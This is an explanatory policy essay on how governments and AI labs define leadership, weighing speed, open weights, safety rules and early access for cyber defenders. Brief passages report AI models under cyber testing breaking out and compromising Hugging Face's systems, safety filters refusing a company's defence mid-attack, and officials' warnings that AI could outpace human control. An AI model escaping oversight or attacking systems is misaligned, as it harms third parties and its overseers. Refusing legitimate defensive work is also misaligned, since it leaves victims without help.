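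In April 2025 the Commission added an industrial strategy, the *AI Continent Action Plan*, which deals mostly with what Europe lacks. The Commission wants up to five "gigafactories", computing centres with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each, and it wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. It also wants more companies to use AI, since only 13.5 per cent did at the time. In *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (2025), Shamir and Khullar cited the plan, along with the British and American ones, as evidence that governments had turned from safety to innovation, sovereignty and competition.

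European officials would reply that trust helps Europe compete. A hospital that buys diagnostic software can't easily check the data behind it or predict how often it will fail. If the law requires the seller to do those checks and show the results, the hospital has less to investigate and may be more willing to buy. A single set of rules also spares companies from learning 27 national sets. Because the EU is a large market, foreign companies may follow its rules everywhere rather than build a separate European product, which would give Europe influence over AI developed elsewhere.

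The argument is plausible, but a company pays for lawyers, records and tests before it sells anything, and it gains only if customers then value the result. A start-up may run out of money before then. The rules also need technical standards that specify how much testing is enough. Without them, a conscientious company can spend heavily and still not know whether it has complied.

By 2026 those standards were late, and the EU postponed the high-risk duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the duties would have started. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The law also tightened some rules by adding bans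 on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

European officials presented the 16-month delay as relief. If they had believed that the duties would soon give their companies an advantage, they should have seen it as a loss. Supporters of the Act can still defend the delay without giving up their argument, because a rule that nobody knows how to follow creates little trust. The EU had also withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, as Shamir and Khullar mention. That directive would have made it easier for people to claim compensation for harm from AI, which might have given cautious buyers another reason to trust the technology.

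The postponement is therefore some evidence against the claim, but it doesn't settle the question. The high-risk duties have never applied, so nobody has been able to observe whether hospitals and employers buy more AI when the duties are in force. The first evidence of this will come in 2028. But the duties on general-purpose models, which are the models most relevant to disputes over release, began in August 2025, before the delay.

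### The United Kingdom: leading by evaluation

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in Britain but belongs to an American company, and the country has few other frontier labs. In January 2025 the government published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, in which the technology investor Matt Clifford made 50 recommendations. He wanted Britain to produce its own important AI companies as well as use other countries' products. He proposed a twentyfold increase in publicly controlled computing power by 2030, special zones for data centres, and wider use of AI in public services. He also advised ministers to keep supporting the AI Safety Institute, and regarded Britain's light regulation as an advantage over stricter regimes.

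A month later, ministers renamed the body the AI Security Institute. It was to focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It still studies whether people can keep control of advanced models, which is a safety question in the older sense.

The institute gives Britain experienced testers, which few other countries have. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the annual budget of the institute's American counterpart at about $10 million, roughly an eighth of the British figure. With experienced testers, a government can question a company's claims about its own model, and other governments may want its advice. Britain can lead in this way without training the best model, but the institute needs access from the companies that train them and, unlike the European Commission,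 can't demand it.

The summer of 2026 showed how much Britain depends on decisions in Washington. In *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, Manthorpe calls Britain the leading "middle power" in AI and describes panic among AI thinkers outside the United States after the Trump administration cut off access to Fable, an Anthropic model. A limit on access can be a security measure for the United States, but it can also mean that British hospitals, companies and defenders lose a tool overnight because of a dispute in which their government has no part.

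In June 2026, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, described his approach as a "third path" between ignoring AI and removing its guardrails (*Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026*, 2026). He wanted to support British businesses and spread the benefits of AI. Andy Burnham succeeded him in July. Around the handover, Manthorpe reported that Burnham's team did not see AI as a priority in itself. By the end of November, the plan was for AI to be the main goal of Britain's year leading the G20, the group of the world's largest economies.

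### The proposal for a G20 compact

On 30 November 2026, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency, which runs through 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates the leaders' summit in Manchester to 27 and 28 November 2027. Burnham has named the compact's principles, but governments have not agreed a text.

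10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public, for instance in science and medicine, and be kept from people who would misuse it.

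Burnham relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, which the institute published as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They were worried that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that people might stop being involved at all. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes them as saying that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they were "highly uncertain" about this. They also saw no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

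A cyberattack had also raised the subject's importance by forcing Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline the week before. Burnham said the attackers appeared to have used AI, though investigators had not identified them. He also said Britain's cyber security agency had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The government's latest budget included £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. A bill before Parliament would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Burnham had earlier announced a partnership with the United States to defend critical infrastructure with AI, according to Diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas*, so British defence also depends partly on American help.

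The institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other governments. If they accept, British methods could become the usual way to check frontier models. That would give Britain influence over AI even though it builds few such models, which is why a safety agreement is also a leadership strategy for Britain.

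G20 members adopted non-binding AI principles in 2019. At the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global compact on AI, with bans on deepfakes and on the use of AI for crime and terrorism (Business Standard, *An AI compact*, 2025). Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, examined 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no language of competition, race or rivalry in their passages on AI governance. He takes this as a sign that cooperation can survive tension between states. It may instead show that diplomats leave their disagreements out of joint statements, since the United States belonged to the G20 throughout those years while its presidents were writing about strategic competitors at home.

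The G20 works by consensus and can't enforce its agreements. Trump has dismissed international guardrails, and his science adviser opposes new international bodies. China supports international governance but wants the UN to be the main channel and is promoting an organisation of its own. Burnham might still get the US and China to sign a statement that people must keep control of AI, since neither government would want to oppose that in public. Agreeing on independent checks on developers will be much harder, because that would mean deciding which inspectors may examine an American or Chinese model before its release.

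### How existing strengths shape the definitions

| Government | What counts as leading | What safety is for | Who should have access |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Use across the economy, influence over global rules, and advanced technology | Orderly adoption and political stability | Users at home and abroad, with support for open-source models |
| European Union | Trustworthy AI and, since 2025, more computing power and wider use | Protecting people and giving buyers confidence | The public under common rules; officials may inspect general-purpose models |
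| United Kingdom | Expertise in testing, wider use, and some strong companies of its own | Keeping people in control and protecting the country from attack | Independent evaluators; other governments can draw on British expertise |

Each government has put something it already does well near the centre of its definition. China's State Council openly lists the country's advantages as plentiful data, a complete industrial system and many places to apply AI, all of which help with adoption. The EU has a large market and long practice in regulating it. Britain has an unusually well-funded testing institute. The United States has the strongest labs and, under Trump, defines leadership mainly by capability.

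Governments sometimes choose a goal because they are weak in that area. China was still trying to catch up when it announced in 2017 that it would lead the world, and the EU wants to build gigafactories because it has too little computing power. An argument can also be right even if it suits whoever makes it. The British institute may be right about the risks even though more testing would make the institute more important.

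Self-interest affects how much weight a government's commitment to safety deserves. It is easy to support safeguards that other countries' companies will have to pay for. The EU faced a harder decision in 2026, when its own businesses were about to bear the cost of the high-risk duties, and it gave them more time. China's State Council would face a hard decision too if a dangerous model forced it to choose between safety and open weights. Britain would give up less under Burnham's proposal, since most of the labs that would have to admit inspectors are American or Chinese.

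## The case for leading by speed

Trump pairs his definition of leadership with advice to keep the lead by building and releasing models quickly. Vice President JD Vance gave the best-known statement of this view in his *Remarks* at the AI Action Summit in Paris: "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Vance, 2025). He thought the winners would be those who built power plants and chip factories. Restricting AI now, he said, would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations".

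The speech pleased American business. Richards (2025), a policy director at the US Chamber of Commerce, called it "a much-needed paradigm shift". R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised its spirit of "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to try a new technology without first getting the government's permission.

On 13 September 2026, the day after the head of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). Jay Clayton rejected a pause later that month, days before he took charge of the Super Intelligence Force. He argued that other countries would keep developing the technology while the United States backed away, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super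 Intelligence Force'*.

David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, has argued for speed all year. At Davos in January he warned that pessimism could make America lose the AI race (Fortune, 2026). In June he feared that a "moral panic" would lead the country to harm itself "and then hand this incredible technology to China" (Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

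### The race argument

Put together, these statements make an argument with four premises:

1. The first country to build very powerful AI gains a lasting advantage.
2. A rival will not wait if the leader slows down.
3. Rules and reviews slow the leader more than the rival.
4. A world that uses the leader's models is safer than one that uses the rival's.

The first three are empirical, so evidence could disprove them. The fourth is partly a judgement about whose political values should shape the technology.

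Alvin Wang Graylin explains the boldest version of the first premise in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, though he considers the premise a "false narrative". In this version, a country builds AI that can do the work of an average office employee and sets it to improve itself. The AI works faster than human programmers, so it soon becomes a superintelligence that "rules the world". If that is right, even a lead of a few months could be decisive, because the leader's system would spend those months pulling further ahead. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, takes the possibility seriously, but he told PBS that a future in which latecomers can't catch up was one of eight that he and Tal Feldman had laid out in *Foreign Affairs*.

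The case for speed also has a commercial version that doesn't depend on superintelligence. Vance wants the United States to be the "partner of choice" for foreign governments and businesses. A health service that has trained its staff on American software and connected its records to it will be slow to switch. But a country could gain this advantage by being early and good without being first, and it could still lose the advantage to a much cheaper rival.

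The bold version also assumes that the winner can control what it has built. Beall (2025) told a House hearing that the United States is in two races: a commercial one with China, and one towards superintelligence that is "humanity against time and our own creation". A country that reaches superintelligence first but cannot control it hasn't won anything. Trump's answer, as the Associated Press summarised it, is that winning would itself help to deal with the risks. That could be true if the leader were willing to give up some of its lead to stop and fix problems.

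On the second premise, Sacks said of China, "It's pretty clear they're not going to stop," in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Clayton says the United States also needs to "stay ahead of" Russia, Iran and North Korea, in Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*.

Sacks was talking about what China would do if America paused alone. China might act differently if both countries agreed to slow down, and Washington has made little effort to find out. According to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), Trump turned down such cooperation in the same week as the Accord, despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping. Supporters of speed can reply that an agreement is worth little unless each side can check what the other is training, and that the country in the lead has more to lose if the other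 cheats.

To support the third premise, Vance cited Europe's experience with its data protection law, the GDPR. He said small firms must pay endless legal costs or risk huge fines, and some have blocked European users. Sacks expects something similar in the United States now that the Democrats have won Congress. On a podcast on 7 November, he predicted a federal department of AI that would have to approve every frontier model. "The regulators give their notes on it," he said, and a lab could not release the model until it had addressed those notes (Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026)). Such a department would bind American labs but not a Chinese lab that sold nothing in the United States.

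Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, accepts that China is closing the gap, but in *An open letter to David Sacks* he denies that too much American regulation is the reason. Federal rules on releasing models have been mostly voluntary, so they can't explain much of China's progress so far. Chinese labs also face rules, including algorithm registration and security assessments. The premise is about the difference between the two countries' regulatory burdens, which a list of American rules can't establish.

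How much a review reduces a lab's lead also depends on whether the lab can keep working in the meantime. Trump's June order provides for a voluntary government review of up to 30 days before release, and he puts the American lead at about a year. If a lab trains its next model while officials examine the current one, its lead in released models shrinks by a month only once. If every review delays the next round of training, the lab loses another month each time. A halt to all development, which Sacks warned about, would shrink the lead far more than either. The third premise is therefore a strong argument against long halts and open-ended approvals, but a fairly weak one against a short review with a deadline.

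Labs can also lose time without an approval law. The Commerce Department's June directive against Anthropic applied only to foreign nationals, but the company could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. Anthropic says it had about 90 minutes' warning. Sacks defended the administration the next day, saying that "the ball is in Anthropic's court." A lab might prefer a review with fixed dates to orders like the June directive.

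Vance made the case for the fourth premise by comparing AI with the cheap cameras and telecoms equipment that authoritarian states have exported. He said that buying from such regimes "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". The opening statement at the hearing where Beall testified described the choice as one between "freedom" and "digital tyranny" (U.S. Congress, 2025). Someone who cares about free speech and elected government may well prefer American models for that reason alone. But whether American models are "safer" also depends on facts, such as whether a Chinese model leaks data and whether an American supplier will still provide its service next month. The June directive gave foreign customers a reason to worry about losing American service. Vance offered them "openness and collaboration" and models free from ideological bias, but neither guarantees that the service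 will continue.

Even if all four premises are true, they support building first more than releasing first. A lab could train the best model in the world and let only its own staff and the armed forces use it. Justifying a quick public release requires a further premise: that sales pay for the next model, that foreign customers will otherwise sign up with the rival, or that release is good for reasons unrelated to a race.

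### Companies and courts as the source of safety

Most people who favour speed also want AI to be safe, but they disagree with advocates of regulation about who should make it so. "I do not want to stop. I want to proceed safely," Sacks told CBS News. He holds that safety is the companies' job: "If you can't control it, then don't do it." A lab worried about its own model can slow down without asking anyone, a point Bolt (2026) makes in the headline *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had wanted stronger protections in the spring, agreed in October that the people at the labs "have to accept responsibility" (Bloomberg, *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*). The White House Accord, which includes internal and external reviews, follows the same principle (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*,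 2026).

Clayton argues that consumer-protection and product-liability laws, together with the Justice Department and other agencies, can deal with the harm AI does. Trump claims "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies" already, in a post quoted in LBC's *Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark warns of 'exponential' threat of AI*. Under liability law, courts can make a company pay for the damage its product causes. This gives the company a reason to test the product before releasing it, and it can choose the tests itself because it understands the product better than any official. It doesn't have to wait for permission to release the product.

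The threat of a lawsuit works best when the damage is small enough for the company to pay for and the victim can show where it came from. If a model helps a stranger shut down a hospital network, the hospital may never learn which model it was. If the damage exceeds everything the company owns, it can't pay the rest, so the threat gives it too little reason to be careful. Payment also comes only after the harm. Much also depends on what a victim must prove, and Europe will soon provide a test of this. Strict liability rules, under which a victim does not have to prove that the maker was careless, take effect there on 9 December 2026, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

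Sacks and Vance reply that government approval has its own dangers, including that it protects big companies. When "a massive incumbent comes to us asking us for safety regulations," Vance said, politicians should ask who benefits. Sacks goes further and warns that virtually any guardrails would concentrate power in a few large AI firms, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI, one of the firms asking for regulation, says it wants the rules to apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier and to leave start-ups alone (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). That would help most small companies, but a start-up that caught up with OpenAI would then have to follow rules that OpenAI had helped to write.

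Vance's question is also worth asking of the advocates of speed. Sacks has invested in companies including SpaceX and Facebook, and Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells more chips when AI companies build faster. AFP's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) names both men as advisers to Trump on AI.

Sacks also fears censorship. He expects officials to withhold approval until a model suppresses "disinformation and misinformation and dissonant thought", as he says they pressed social media companies to do during the pandemic. The proposals now before Congress are narrower. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wants independent experts to test models against safety standards. Senators from both parties have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. The plan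 closest to what Sacks fears comes from Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect for Michigan, who wants an agency that could "block releases" and order a shutdown. Narrow wording in today's bills would only partly address Sacks's concern, because he is worried about how a later government might use such a power.

Clayton says the government can promote both the industry and safety, as it did with aviation and, in his time at the Securities and Exchange Commission, with investment. Both comparisons are awkward for him because they involve checks before release, which the advocates of speed want to avoid for AI. American regulators certify a new type of airliner before it carries passengers, and a company must normally file disclosures with the commission before it sells shares to the public.

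### Learning by release

Two further arguments for speed would hold even if China had no AI industry. The first is that people learn things from a released model that they can't learn in a laboratory. A lab may have a few hundred testers, but once a model is public, millions of people use it, in languages the testers don't speak and with software they have never seen. Some of the model's faults appear only then.

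Release also gives society time to adapt. Teachers can't redesign their exams around a system they have never used, and judges can't work out how to treat evidence it produces. If a lab trained models in private and released one every three years, the public would have to cope with three years of progress at once. Frequent releases, which supporters often call iterative deployment, divide the same progress into smaller steps.

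Learning this way is safe only if people can survive the mistakes and correct them. A developer can fix a chatbot's bad advice about a tax form within days, but when a model helps someone break into a water company, the developer learns about the fault after the damage. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made this point about AI in general: "The worst time to react to an exponential [threat] is when it's too late." Some serious faults also appear before any release, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

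A lab could instead release the model in stages and learn from a few thousand vetted users first. Advocates of speed can answer that vetted users are unusually skilled and well-behaved, so a trial with them will miss much of what happens once the public has access. That is a fair reason to open access eventually, in small steps. It is a weaker reason to make a large jump in capability, or to release a new model every few months if schools and courts need longer to adjust to each one.

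### The people who wait

The second argument is that delay harms people. If a model can help find a cure, some patients will die because of a three-month delay. These deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patients afterwards. On 29 September, a reporter asked Trump what a bad actor could do with the technology. He responded by talking about what "a good actor" could do in medicine, where he said people were finding solutions "they never thought even possible" (Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026)). Earlier that month, he had said AI would be "more good than bad, but by a lot."

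He may be right about that, and a delay could still be worth it. The question is whether waiting improves the balance by more than it costs. Suppose a new model would help doctors to prevent 1,000 deaths a month, and the lab holds it back for three months of tests. The wait costs about 3,000 lives. If the tests reduce the chance of a disaster that would kill a million people by one percentage point, they save 10,000 lives on average, and the lab should wait. If they reduce it by only a tenth of a point, they save 1,000, and the lab should release the model now. In general, waiting makes sense when

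*reduction in the chance of disaster × size of the disaster > benefit per month × months of delay.*

Nobody knows these numbers for a real model. The argument supports speed for people who expect large benefits and think disaster is very unlikely, but it gives people with the opposite expectations an equally good reason to wait. The harm of delay also depends on who has to wait. A lab can avoid much of it by giving the model to hospitals and medical researchers at once while it tests the version for the public.

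Supporters of speed can reply, regardless of the numbers, that officials are bad at making this trade-off. An official who approves a harmful model will be blamed for it, but hardly anyone will notice a benefit that came late, so officials who want to keep their jobs will tend to wait too long. Companies have the opposite bias, because they earn money from a release straight away while much of the harm may fall on people who aren't their customers.

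### Leadership through open weights

Much of the industry thinks of speed as how fast a model spreads. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter on the subject. The signatories of the original version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), include Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Willison (2026) writes in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft led the effort. He reads the letter as an attempt to stop the government from restricting open-weight models, and calls this "a reasonable consideration" after what had happened to Fable.

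The signatories say in their letter that American leadership will depend on whether the country builds "a strong, open ecosystem that diffuses into every sector", not on a single frontier model. In their view, a country leads when others build on its models. A start-up or a university can adapt an open-weight model without paying frontier prices, and a customer can change suppliers without losing what it has built. The signatories ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defend distillation as a normal technique, but concede that unlawful copying of closed models is a real problem.

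The letter's signatories acknowledge the main risk, that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They answer that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They want many people to examine each model, and they want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". This applies the argument about learning by release to the one kind of release that a developer can't take back. Clayton is less comfortable with this kind of release and has warned that open models can also serve "nefarious" purposes.

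OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing from the first list. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* observed that the three companies lead in closed models and had the most to gain from a crackdown on open ones. By 3 August, the list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had grown to more than 270 names, including Google, OpenAI, Amazon and SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

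The letter is hard to reconcile with the race argument. If a lead of a few months is decisive, an American lab should not publish its best weights, because Chinese labs can download them the same day. But if leadership depends on how many people build on a country's models, a short lead in capability matters much less, and so does a short delay for tests. Fortune (2026) noted when the letter came out that China's government also argues for openness. Fortune added that Huang has called Chinese open models "excellent" and once said that "China will win the AI race".

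OpenAI's Chris Lehane offers a way to reconcile safety and rapid release. Most open models compete on cost, control and response time, he writes, and few are at the frontier. A country could therefore publish good models freely and still keep its most powerful ones closed for a while. This compromise depends on how far behind the frontier the open models stay. Lehane expects that they "will increasingly approach today's frontier", which would bring them to the level of cyber capability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos.

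## The case that safety and defender access are part of leadership

The frontier labs have written the most detailed case for counting safeguards as part of a country's lead. On 9 September 2026, Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, wrote that the United States "cannot win the AI era on capability alone". Supporters of this view think a country leads only if its frontier models are safe and its network defenders get them before attackers do. President Biden had already made safeguards part of leadership in 2023. The labs added early access for defenders in 2026, when their own models became good enough to break into other companies' systems.

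Advocates of this view make three arguments, about trust, defence and influence, and often don't separate them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), for example, moves in a single sentence from the need to secure critical infrastructure to the need for an American lead in AI. The arguments have different premises, so a reader can reject one and still accept the others.

### Trust

Lehane argues that being technically ahead will matter little if people, institutions and governments don't trust AI enough to adopt it. He calls strong safeguards "part of the infrastructure required for widespread adoption". His argument holds only if a country gains from AI mainly by using it, distrust keeps many people from using it, and safeguards on frontier models reduce that distrust.

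Few people dispute that widespread use matters. Vance wants foreign customers, the companies behind the July letter on open weights want AI in every sector, and China's State Council sets targets for adoption. The trust argument presents safeguards as a way to win users, so it can appeal to people who want more users but have no interest in safety for its own sake.

It is less clear that distrust holds many users back. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes Chinese labs as the global default for open-weight AI and says they win today largely on price. The same think tank says independent tests have found these models far easier to jailbreak and hijack than American ones. If so, many software developers have chosen the cheaper model over the safer one. A hospital or a tax office might choose differently because it is responsible for other people's records,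 but Lehane doesn't estimate how much safeguards would increase use.

Safeguards may also fail to address the reasons people distrust AI. Many Americans resent it because of electricity prices and jobs, and a test for dangerous cyber skills does nothing about either. Even people who worry about dangerous models can't easily judge a lab's assurance that its own model is safe. Lehane proposes independent verification under rules that elected governments set. A lawsuit against OpenAI shows why buyers might want that. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued the company over its testing practices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI called the suit unfair.

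One reason to require safeguards by law, even if they attract customers, is that labs share much of their reputation. If one lab's model shuts down a hospital network, buyers may turn against every lab, and careful labs would lose business too. Some of the trust a careful lab earns also benefits its competitors. Each lab therefore has a reason to spend less on safety than would be good for the industry as a whole, and a rule that binds all the large labs would correct this.

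### Defence

When Anthropic restricted Mythos to trusted partners in April, it said the model could surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could have used the flaw to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Anthropic warned that such capabilities would soon spread to people less committed to using them safely.

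In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the interval before that happens the "defender's window". OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals from October, describes it as a brief period in which defenders have a "meaningful but potentially temporary advantage".

The argument starts from the claim that attackers will eventually get the capability no matter what any one lab does. Defenders can get it before attackers do only if someone builds it first and chooses to share it with them. They must then fix enough flaws before attackers catch up.

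A temporary head start for defenders could have lasting effects because much of the world's software contains old bugs that nobody has noticed, and a bug is gone once a maintainer fixes it and users install the fix. Defenders can also read and change their own code, which attackers often can't. Brockman hopes there will be fewer new bugs too. OpenAI is training models to write more secure code, and he expects them to help with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program behaves as intended.

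Brockman tried a publicly available model on his personal website. It found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them in an hour. He concedes that many of them probably weren't exploitable on their own. He can also approve any change to his site immediately, and nobody suffers if it goes down for an afternoon, whereas a hospital has to check that a fix won't interrupt the machines its patients depend on.

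The same head start over attackers can be long enough for one organisation and too short for another. Suppose attackers get an equally capable model eight months after it is first released to defenders. A bank that gets access on the first day and needs three months to find and fix its worst flaws finishes with five months to spare. A water company that gets access after six months and needs four months finishes two months late. The average head start is a poor guide to whether the water company has enough time, and it may also have the fewest staff.

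This is the concern behind OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter published on 27 August. More than 100 companies and organisations signed it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, banks and security firms, as Otto (2026) reported in *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July, also signed. The signatories want every organisation to treat cyber defence as urgently as a live incident, with only critical business operations taking priority. They want operators who can't patch a system without disrupting an essential service to protect it in other ways. They also ask security firms to give infrastructure operators hands-on help, and to measure progress by how many organisations are protected and whether the fixes work.

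Even supporters of the defence argument disagree about how many defenders should get the strongest models. In the spring, Anthropic limited Mythos to a small group, while OpenAI argued against confining such tools to a few approved partners. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said that malicious groups "don't need the most advanced frontier models to cause real harm", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). This is a good reason to equip more defenders, but it also means that defenders have already lost their head start against attacks that a mid-tier model can carry out.

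By June the two companies' positions were closer. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools. But it said it couldn't release Mythos-level capabilities to everyone until it had much stronger protections against misuse. It hadn't yet built those protections and knew of no other developer that had.

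Protections against misuse can also hinder defence. Mint's *America needs a 911 line for cybersecurity*, an opinion piece by two Yale law students, describes a 48-hour attack on the software company OpenCode in October. Frontier models helped the company at first, but then their safety filters made them refuse. Attackers can avoid such refusals by using open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenCode had already applied to OpenAI's defender programme, and by coincidence OpenAI accepted it during the attack. The students want the government to run an emergency service that gives victims monitored access to unrestricted models for, say, 72 hours. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that the August letter included a similar request, though in the version on OpenAI's website the request to labs is only for "responsible model access".

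The argument would also fail if defenders could find flaws much faster than they could fix them. Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck had become verifying, disclosing and patching what its model found. Unless that changes, a head start mostly gives defenders a longer list of unfixed flaws in their own systems. Anthropic's partners now also use Mythos to write patches, but people still have to test and install them.

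### Does building first hasten the danger?

A lab that builds a powerful hacking model may help attackers catch up sooner, and so help create the threat it is equipping defenders to face. The defence argument rests on the assumption that the lab can't affect when attackers catch up. But the lab's rivals learn that such a model is possible and spend more on building one. They may also train their own models on its outputs, and thieves may steal its weights.

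The attack on Hugging Face shows that the danger can also come directly from the lab. OpenAI was testing its models' cyber skills with reduced safeguards when the models broke out and compromised Hugging Face's systems. Brockman admits that OpenAI "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its models. These models were supposed to give defenders a head start, but they attacked Hugging Face before it had one.

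The labs reply that comparable models will come from elsewhere. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* cites April reports that OpenAI was about six months behind. In August, Brockman said some open-weight models were only a few months behind the frontier in cyber skills. On this view, a lab that holds back doesn't prevent the danger and may let a less careful developer reach the same capabilities first.

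This is a good reply to anyone who thinks one lab could keep such capabilities out of the world by stopping. It doesn't settle whether the lab's work makes the danger arrive sooner, because every estimate of how far followers lag comes from cases where the leader went ahead. A follower six months behind might have got there just as soon on its own, or it might have copied the leader and would otherwise have needed two years.

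Whether waiting helps defenders depends on whether attackers develop hacking models independently or copy whoever builds one first. In an invented example, a leading lab could build such a model in April, the runner-up will build one in October, and attackers will have one by December if the leader goes ahead. If the attackers work independently, they will have one in December anyway, so waiting cuts the defenders' head start from eight months to two. If they depend on copying, they may need eight months from October, until the following June. Defenders then get an eight-month head start either way, and waiting gives everyone an extra six months to prepare with weaker tools.

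When the leader waits, defenders lose less if the runner-up would also share its model with them. In April the reported runner-up to Anthropic was OpenAI, which has its own defender programme. The labs' reply is much stronger when the next developer would publish its model's weights on the first day.

The reply is weakest when every lab uses it, because each can truthfully say that its own pause would change little, even though a pause by all of them could change a great deal. Lehane partly accepts this. He writes that if OpenAI can't meet certain safety bars without slowing the growth of capabilities, it should prioritize the safety bars, and he wants international standards for when development should slow or stop.

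Governments could also lengthen the window by making models harder to copy. In October, Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would have NIST and the industry define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for stopping them. In MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, Whitesides says that each month without theft by China and other adversaries is "a month we gain to build the safeguards this technology needs". That is true only if American labs use the month to build safeguards rather than a more capable model, which would need stronger safeguards.

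### Influence

The influence argument is that only those at the frontier can set its safety norms, so a country that cares about safety has to stay there. Anthropic said in April that the new cyber capabilities were another reason the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead". In June, OpenAI called leadership in advanced computing "a frontier safety strategy" in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) and asked for stronger export controls. It argued that computing capacity lets the government evaluate and govern frontier models when national security requires it.

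Being at the frontier gives a lab some power over how others behave. Anthropic decided who could use Mythos and made new partners meet its security requirements before giving them access. A lab can also build relationships by sharing its models with allies. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO's communications agency, the EU's cyber agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among the company's users. Officials who rely on an American model have a reason to care about American rules for it.

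Britain and the EU have influence without having the best models, Britain through its testers and the EU through the size of its market.

Influence at the frontier may also have little effect on the models just behind it. A developer who downloads DeepSeek's weights doesn't have to accept any conditions from Anthropic. If Chinese open-weight models are the default for much of the world, as the Manhattan Institute believes, American labs could agree on good safety norms that most users never encounter. To address this, the institute proposes protecting labs from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, the labs would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The United States would then gain influence by spreading its models more widely, as the signatories of the July letter wanted.

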